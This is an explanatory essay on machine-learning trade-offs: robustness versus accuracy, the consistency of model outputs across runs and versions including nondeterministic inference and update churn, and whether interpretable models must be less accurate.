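Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies models that learn a new task from labelled examples in their prompt, without further training. The analysis covers simplified versions of the networks behind language models, on tasks in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. For independent features, the most accurate classifier gives each feature the weight

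mean / variance

while the most robust classifier gives it the weight

mean / (variance + τ)

where τ grows with the size of the permitted change. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, so it relies heavily on the faint but steady feature. If τ is 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.1. Ordinary accuracy then falls from about 92 to 85 per cent, and accuracy under attack rises from about 1 to 69 per cent.

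Kumano proves that under mild conditions this loss remains even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in the prompt. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that a perfectly accurate and robust answer exists and asked why training fails to find it. The two results are compatible because the classes in Kumano's tasks overlap, so no such answer exists there. In experiments on photographs, adversarial training lowered average ordinary accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 per cent on one collection and from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent on another, though the second drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

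Even in a task where accuracy and robustness conflict, the conflict need not apply to every change in the input. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) show that simple linear classifiers can be protected against changes in some directions without losing accuracy, while protecting them in other directions makes them less accurate.

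### Where defended image models stand

Researchers have improved ordinary and robust accuracy together. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a well-known defended model from 2018 has an ordinary accuracy of 87.1 per cent and a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent, with a limit of 8 brightness steps. The leading model, from 2024, reaches 93.7 and 73.7 per cent with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leader has 75.2 per cent ordinary and 42.7 per cent robust accuracy.

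Some trade-off remains among the best models. One CIFAR-10 entry combines an accurate network with a robust one and reaches 95.2 per cent ordinary accuracy, 1.5 points more than the leader, but its robust accuracy is 5.7 points lower. Other attacks could reduce even these robust accuracy figures. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, explains that the leaderboard accepts outside evaluations because developers might tune defences to its standard attacks. One model scored 75.3 per cent on those attacks but 73.1 per cent on a tailored attack.

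The measured accuracy loss depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. RobustBench's leading model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the one undefended model it lists, which has an ordinary accuracy of 94.8 per cent. But the best undefended CIFAR-10 models reach 99.5 per cent, almost 6 points above the leader. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated such gaps for 186 defended models, including those in this table.

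| Benchmark | Mean loss against the same network design (points) | Mean loss against the best ordinary model (points) | Loss of the ten most robust models against the best ordinary model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its limit here is 4 brightness steps. The comparison with the same design is a fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models also differ in other ways. It is still imprecise, because Bunzel had no published accuracy for about half of the designs and used the figure for a related design instead. For ImageNet, he used the accuracy of ordinary networks trained by an older recipe, which probably makes the loss look too small. The larger gaps are more relevant to a buyer who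 wants the most accurate model available, since they would be giving up that model.

### Changes that nobody chose

Most systems encounter bad lighting, new cameras and new hospitals far more often than deliberate attacks. Accuracy and robustness conflict less under these ordinary changes. For example, the larger network that D'Amour and colleagues tested was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every type of distorted photograph they reported. For deliberate attacks, however, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that the more accurate of 18 undefended ImageNet models tended to be easier to fool. The paper suggests that a model must be sensitive to small details to tell similar dog breeds apart, which also lets smaller changes mislead it.

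Higher accuracy does not guarantee better results after a natural change either. For instance, the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested could recognise its training hospitals, but this did not help it in Indiana. Accuracy gains from a better network or more varied data are likely to carry over, while gains from a cue that exists only where the developer collected the data are not.

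## Why do accurate systems give different answers from run to run and version to version?

A system's answers can change even when its input does not. A chatbot may answer a question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon, and a new version of a model often fails on cases that the old version got right. Accuracy is an average over cases, so it can rise while both kinds of change continue. Developers can reduce both. The main drawback of making runs repeatable is lower speed, while making a new version behave like its predecessor can sacrifice some of the accuracy gained by updating.

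### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a system succeeds on a task with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a system succeeds on each run with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99 per cent, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can tell which runs succeeded. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run a coding agent four times and keep whichever program passes, so pass@4 is the relevant number. An airline whose agent answers the same refund question from four customers needs all four answers to be right, which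 is what pass^4 measures.

Two agents that average 90 per cent accuracy across a benchmark's tasks can behave very differently. An agent that always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 90 per cent. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on each task has a pass@4 of 99.99 per cent and a pass^4 of 66 per cent, as calculated above. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore measures how much the set of tasks an agent fails changes between attempts.

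### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but require the same reasoning.

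Under the strictest score, family pass^4, a model earns credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The score therefore combines consistency across attempts with robustness to small changes in the question.

Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their family pass@4, which measures what a model can do at least once, was 100 per cent, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

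The best model's mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single attempts. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and independently, it would have given 16 right answers in about 70 per cent of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4 per cent. This concentration helps developers, who can look for the weak spots and send those questions elsewhere. Many of them involve pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers across all models, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

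The gap is probably wider on this benchmark than on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is below the leading models. The benchmark therefore shows that these models are less reliable than their single-attempt scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

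Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and makes independent errors that it never detects, will fail a 23-step task slightly more often than it succeeds.

### Agents became more accurate faster than they became reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents on such longer tasks. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

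Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, the team divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Across repeated runs: success or failure, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
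| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its actual results, in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks operating rules, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for success or failure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² introduced earlier, with p the success rate on each task. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, at 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

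1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. Using so few attempts raises scores a little, so an agent whose every attempt was a coin toss would average 0.2 rather than 0.

Outcome consistency can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Of two agents that are each 60 per cent accurate, one that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks scores 1, while one with a 60 per cent chance of success on every task scores 0.04 over many attempts. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy figure. The version of the paper published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, corrects a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency, and its consistency figures supersede those in the earlier preprint.

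Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the team's own summary, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to check against a log.

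Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a model that fails a task every time counts as consistent on it, and small models have more tasks that they always fail. Repeated failure is probably also why the team found some models more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks.

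Differences in settings also make older and newer models harder to compare. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could by setting the control for it, called temperature, to zero. Users cannot change this setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the researchers left those models at the vendor's default. Some newer models may therefore look less consistent than they would at temperature zero. This would not explain the whole pattern, since consistency is only one of the three dimensions in the average, but it weakens the evidence that consistency itself has stalled.

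### Does reliability need separate attention?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to two objections to measuring reliability separately. The first is that capable enough models will be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Meanwhile, two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. An operator can find and guard against the tasks an agent fails if they are the same each time, but not if they change from run to run.

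*Humanity's First Exam* partly supports both sides. Its best models have high single-attempt and family scores, so capability and reliability do rise together. But among the top five, single-attempt scores differ by about 2 points, while family pass^4 differs by about 12. Single-attempt scores alone would therefore be little help in choosing between those models.

The second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is not much use, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against making language models deterministic at all. Rabanser and colleagues reply that an operator can leave out any metric that does not suit the application, or give it less weight. This seems right, and it also means that no single reliability score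 suits every buyer, since a bank that approves loans needs the same answer for the same applicant but a novelist does not need the same plot ideas each time.

### Why identical requests get different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. On most hosted services, the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the output should not vary.

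Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A token's score depends on many such sums, which a graphics processor splits into pieces, adds in parallel and then combines.

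A typical language model computation usually contains no operation whose result depends on which piece finishes first, according to a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025). If a processor receives exactly the same group of requests twice, it returns exactly the same numbers. The post shows that the unpredictable order in which pieces finish is not the main cause of different answers, although many engineers assumed it was.

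To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. The software splits its sums in whichever way is fastest for that batch size. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The resulting differences in scores are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different token. The Thinking Machines researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and received 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

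*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a busy server and compared the replies. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs of replies had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. Two such texts can still mean the same thing, but for an agent, one changed word may lead to a different search or command, and every later step depends on the result.

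### What repeatable answers cost

The Thinking Machines researchers removed the variation by rewriting the software so that it splits sums the same way whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 replies to their test prompt were then identical. But the software can no longer choose the fastest split for each batch, which slows it down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by about 61.5 per cent. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, described an improved version that cut the loss to about 34 per cent.

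Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 24 to 36 per cent when all the requests were available at the start. On a live server receiving 12 requests a second, the median time to complete a request rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. The mode also slows replies for users who don't need repeatable answers. With 11 ordinary requests in progress, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic reply, all of them had to use the slower software, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

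The researchers' alternative, LLM-42, writes text at full speed and checks it afterwards. At regular intervals it recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the sums are always split the same way. If a token differs from the recomputed one, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. It does this only for requests that need repeatable answers, and releases their text only after the check. When 2 per cent of requests needed repeatable answers, the median time on the same live server was 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds when repeatability was not guaranteed for any request.

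Later work has reduced the slowdown further. *CoRun* (August 2026) pads each batch to control its shape, so that ordinary fast software always splits the sums in the same way. In tests on three large models, it produced 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than batch-invariant software.

However, some published measurements of how much repeatability slows a server leave out a common feature. Servers normally save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, as when a company puts the same long instructions before every question. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes that SGLang's published speed tests had this feature switched off. Reuse matters because it changes how many tokens the server computes at once, which can also change how sums are split. The paper studies the differences that reuse alone causes, with each request sent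 on its own so that other users' requests could not interfere. LLM-42 also cannot yet share saved work between requests, so an operator that relies heavily on this feature may lose more speed to repeatability than the published figures suggest.

Deterministic serving leaves accuracy largely unchanged. Suppose that, because of rounding, a model answers a question correctly in 70 per cent of runs. If serving is deterministic, its answer will be either always right or always wrong, and nobody knows in advance which. There is no reason to expect rounding to favour right answers, so over many such questions average accuracy should stay about the same, while pass^4 goes up and pass@4 goes down. Deterministic serving helps people who need to reproduce a result, such as an engineer looking for a bug or an auditor replaying a disputed decision. A customer who rewords the question may still get a different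 answer, because the new wording changes the scores by much more than rounding does.

### Updates that fix some cases and break others

Repeatable serving holds only as long as the model stays the same. When a developer replaces it, some answers change for good. The harmful part of this churn, or disagreement between versions, consists of negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between them:

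new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

An update that raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent may introduce new errors in 0 to 8 per cent of cases, depending on how much the two versions' errors overlap.

| Overlap between the two versions' errors | Cases fixed (per cent) | Cases broken (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Every new error is also an old error | 2 | 0 |
| The errors are independent | 9.2 | 7.2 |
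| No error is shared | 10 | 8 |

Independent errors are nearly as disruptive as errors that never overlap. Two versions usually share many errors because some cases are hard for any model, so real updates tend to fall between the first two rows.

An update that gets cases wrong that the old version got right hurts people who have adapted to the old version. A doctor who has learned which scans a program misreads will check those scans and trust the program on the rest. If an update moves the errors to other scans, she will trust the program where it is now wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate update can make a person and a program less accurate as a team for this reason.

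Churn also makes it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement, as Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues pointed out in their 2016 paper *Launch and Iterate*. Suppose a new version gets 20 more cases right on a test of 1,000. If it fixed 20 cases and broke none, chance alone would produce that result about once in a million tries, as often as 20 coin tosses all come up heads. If it fixed 100 and broke 80, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The developer needs a bigger test set to be confident about the second update, although the gain in accuracy is the same.

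### Training a new version on the old one's answers

One way to reduce churn is to train the new model partly on the old model's outputs. In the simplest form, the developer replaces each true outcome in the training data with a mixture:

target = (1 − a) × true outcome + a × old model's probability

Suppose a borrower repaid her loan, so the true outcome is 1, and the old model had given her a 90 per cent chance of repaying. If the old model's prediction has a weight of a = 0.4, the target is 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, which is close to the true outcome. If the old model had wrongly given her a 20 per cent chance, the target would be 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68, so training would still push the new model towards the right answer, though less strongly. But if a were 0.9, the target would fall to 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the new model would learn to repeat the mistake. How much accuracy the new model loses therefore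 depends on how strongly the developer ties it to the old one. At a = 1, the new model is trained only to imitate the old one and would improve on it only by accident.

With moderate settings, training a new classifier to agree with an earlier one can reduce accuracy only slightly. Milani Fard and colleagues trained classifiers this way and reported fewer changed predictions on several benchmark datasets without harm to accuracy. This would be expected if some near-optimal models agree with the old version more than others do.

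Plain imitation treats the old model's right and wrong answers alike. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2021 paper, addresses this for image classifiers with focal distillation, which gives extra weight to training images that the old model classified correctly. This pushes the new model harder to keep the old model's right answers than its wrong ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also found that negative flips fell further, without affecting the new model's accuracy, when the old model was a group of networks whose outputs were combined. This is probably because the combined answers depend less on the accidents of any one training run, which makes them easier for another model to match. However, running several networks takes more computing power.

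Language models add another difficulty, because the company that adapts a model is often not the one that updates it. A company may train a small add-on, called an adapter, to fit a general model to its own task, only for the supplier to release a new general model. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues found that retraining the adapter on the new model with exactly the same procedure produced negative flips across a range of tasks and models. They then trained a further adapter to bring the updated system closer to the old one where that helped. This cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most of them remained even in the best case.

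### Hosted models that change without the customer's involvement

All of these methods require access to both versions of the model. A customer who uses a model over the internet has access to neither, and can only observe that its answers have changed.

A change in a model's behaviour can be mistaken for a change in its accuracy. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had much ability to tell the difference. The update had changed the model's usual answer, which would still have caused problems for customers whose software relied on the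 old one.

More recent models show changes of this kind too. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to state its confidence after finishing a task. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 stood out because its confidence matched how often it was right. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in the study that was consistently underconfident. If a company passes cases to staff whenever the agent's confidence is below 80 per cent, switching to the newer model could leave staff handling many more cases that the agent had completed correctly. The company could not predict this by comparing the two models' accuracy.

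A hosted model's answers can also change when the model itself does not. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described server faults that had made Claude's replies worse over several weeks. One fault sent requests to servers set up for very long prompts, affecting 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Differences between serving programs can be large even when nothing is broken. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which switching only the software that ran a model changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

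Variation between runs makes changes between versions harder to measure. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of success on every case and a customer runs it twice on the same test, the first run will succeed and the second will fail in about 9 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.1), and the reverse will happen in another 9 per cent. If the customer believed the second run came from a new version, an update would seem to have broken 9 per cent of cases. To avoid this mistake, the customer can run the old version several times before an update, measure how often its results differ between runs, and attribute only the changes beyond that rate to the new version.

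## Does a model that people can read have to be less accurate?

On data that fit in a table, such as loan records and criminal histories, the best models that people can read, called interpretable models, are usually about as accurate as any others. On photographs, speech and text, large neural networks are much more accurate than any model a person can read. Redesigning those networks to make them readable usually reduces their accuracy somewhat or requires far more computing power.

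### The Occam dilemma

Around 2000, most statisticians used simple equations whose terms they could explain to a client. Breiman (2001) urged them to judge models by their accuracy on new cases, and warned that the most accurate models would be hard to understand. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are better.

Breiman's main evidence came from decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to its features. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and takes a majority vote. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets he reported, including these five.

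| Dataset | Error of single tree (per cent) | Error of forest (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest's advantage varies widely between datasets. It made nearly 75% fewer errors than the single tree on letters, but only about 4% fewer on diabetes.

In another example, with 155 hepatitis patients, the forest misclassified 12.3 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, misclassified 17.4 per cent. When Breiman gave logistic regression only one of the 19 variables, one that the forest had identified as important, its error fell to 15.7 per cent. Simplifying the readable model made it more accurate, leaving it wrong on about five more patients than the forest.

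Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disputed the dilemma at the time, replying that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells the exchange and sides with Hoadley. She also objects that Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks questions by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best whole tree. His table therefore compares forests with only one way of growing trees, and a more accurate readable tree may have existed.

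A familiar chart later depicted the supposed conflict, placing types of model along a slope from accurate but opaque to readable but inaccurate. One version appeared in a 2016 call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this version was not based on data and its axes had no units. Policy writing has repeated the idea. For example, Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* warns that there is often a trade-off between performance and explainability, especially with neural networks.

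### Why noisy outcomes leave room for a simple model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that a readable model need not be less accurate. She argues that when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical features can have different outcomes, the set of near-optimal models tends to be large. A large and varied set probably contains at least one simple model, so accurate readable models should often exist, even if they are hard to find.

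A small calculation shows why noise matters. Suppose two models disagree about 10 per cent of loan applicants, and the first predicts that all of these applicants will repay. If all of them do repay, the first model is 10 points more accurate overall. But if each has only a 55 per cent chance of repaying, the first model is right about 55 per cent of them and the second about 45 per cent, so the difference in overall accuracy is

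0.10 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.01

or one percentage point. A simple model can therefore ignore a complicated pattern in noisy data and lose little accuracy.

Noise also makes complex models harder to train. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, random outcomes make a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so a flexible model is more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. When developers see poor results on held-out cases, they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the models is near-optimal.

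The weak point in Rudin's argument is the word "probably", because a set could contain millions of accurate models that are all complicated. Her conclusion requires some knowledge of how simple models are distributed among complex ones.

### Measuring the near-optimal set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to supply this missing step. They measure the size of the near-optimal set by what they call the Rashomon ratio:

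ratio = number of near-optimal models / number of all models in the class

For classes with infinitely many models, volumes replace the counts.

Their simplest theorem assumes that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1 per cent are near-optimal. If the simple class contains 526 models, the chance that none of them is near-optimal is only about 0.5 per cent (0.99^526). If only 0.1 per cent of the complex models were near-optimal, the simple class would need 5,156 models to have the same chance of containing a near-optimal one.

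When at least one simple model is near-optimal, the following holds with high probability:

lowest training error among simple models ≤ lowest true error among complex models + tolerance + sampling term

With 10,000 training cases, and a 1 per cent chance that the bound fails, the sampling term is about 1.5 percentage points.

In practice, simple models are not a random sample, as the researchers acknowledge. A second theorem instead assumes that every near-optimal complex model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar losses. The near-optimal set must then contain at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of a fixed radius that fit inside it. A bigger set fits more balls, so the theorem guarantees more simple models. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model is always nearby, which developers can check for some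 classes of model but usually not for the ones they use.

The experiments give more direct support. Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio on 38 public datasets by sampling 250,000 decision trees, each up to seven questions deep, for each split of the data. They counted a tree as near-optimal if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest error achieved by any of five standard algorithms. Wherever the ratio was comparatively large, the five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, performed within about five points of one another. They sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small.

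Even the "large" ratios were only about one tree in 10^39. At that ratio, the random-sample theorem would require a simple class with more than 10^39 models, so it cannot explain the experimental results. The ratio can also look too small when features are correlated or when the class includes many useless models. A tolerance of five points is also generous, since for a lender it could mean 500 more wrong decisions in every 10,000.

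The practical advice is easier to defend than the theory. A developer can first run several standard algorithms, which takes little effort. If they perform about equally well, the near-optimal set may be large, and searching harder for a readable model is likely to be worthwhile.

The ratio can also help a developer choose how complex a model to allow. As Semenova and colleagues permitted deeper trees, the lowest training error fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same. Beyond some depth, the error barely fell and the ratio dropped steeply. They suggest stopping at this turning point, which they call the Rashomon elbow.

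### Scoring systems, trees and additive models

FICO's credit data provide a good test because the organisers of a 2018 competition that used them assumed an accurate model would be unreadable. They asked entrants to build a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to inspect, and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports these results for predicting loan default.

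| Model | Readable | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 30.3 |
| Eight-layer neural network | No | 27.8 |
| Boosted trees | No | 27.7 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | No | 27.3 |
| Single tree with seven end points | Yes | about 28 |
| Additive model with 11 features | Yes | 27.6 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 26.9 |
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 26.2 |

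Results varied by about two points between test samples, so the models' ranking means little. The readable models are as accurate as the rest. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, which converts the feature's value into a score, and then adds up the scores. The score for rearrest risk, for example, can fall with age and then level off, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it has to change at a constant rate.

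Scoring systems are simpler still. Rudin gives one for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five items, each worth one point or minus one. Someone with no prior arrests scores 1 if aged 18 to 24, which corresponds to a 50 per cent risk, and −1 if aged 40 or over, which corresponds to 11.9 per cent. An algorithm selected the items and the points from data.

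Rudin's most quoted example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. This is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because the comparison does not test a complicated learning algorithm. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison does show that the tool's secrecy and long questionnaire do not make its predictions more accurate than the three rules.

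A short model can also be more accurate in use than its test score suggests. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3 per cent of those with three entries. Readable models can help developers find bad data too. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from showing readable models to engineers, who noticed problems in the data that the team could then fix.

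Finding a good short model takes more computation than training an ordinary one. To find the three-rule list, the algorithm minimised

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm rules out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Breiman could not have run these searches in 2001. General-purpose software for such problems has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026).

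Many of these comparisons come from Rudin's own group, which develops the readable methods. *It's Just Not That Simple*, by a separate team (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues), found much the same on overall accuracy, but with an exception. The team predicted which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. In both tasks the best black box was right 89 per cent of the time and the best readable model 88 per cent.

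In the housing task, however, the purpose was to choose a quarter of the houses for tax inspectors to visit. The best black box was right for about 85 per cent of the houses it ranked highest, and the best readable model for about 78 per cent. A city that compared the two on overall accuracy would see almost no difference, but its inspectors would make noticeably more wasted visits with the readable model. Developers therefore need to compare models on the measure that the decision depends on before they give up readability or insist on it.

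Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems reasonable for tabular data, where searching for an accurate readable model is practical and often succeeds. Some operators have gone further. Amsterdam, for example, chose a readable model to screen welfare applications.

### Readable models that people misread

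Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in property for the housing task. Each participant used one black box and one readable model. The black box was a random forest, shown either alone or with a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The readable model was either a decision tree shown as a diagram or a linear regression shown as a formula.

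Participants had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house, and then name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The researchers found no significant difference between black boxes and readable models on either task. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing.

Participants did worst on the second task with the decision tree, because many picked the feature at the top of the diagram, which is not necessarily the most important one. Suppose a tree splits first on whether a student has failed a course before, and then on absences in both branches. Absences may then determine more of the predictions than past failures do. A reader has to trace many cases through the tree to see this, and most participants spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey.

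The study's limits make it a poor argument for black boxes. Every participant received a general ranking of the features, which gave even those with a black box the answer to the second question. Some participants misunderstood that question and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house. The tasks also measured quick comprehension by ordinary users, but an auditor can work out a tree's exact answer for any case by hand, which nobody can realistically do with a forest of 100 trees. The study does show that making a model readable doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, and that users may need training or a better display.

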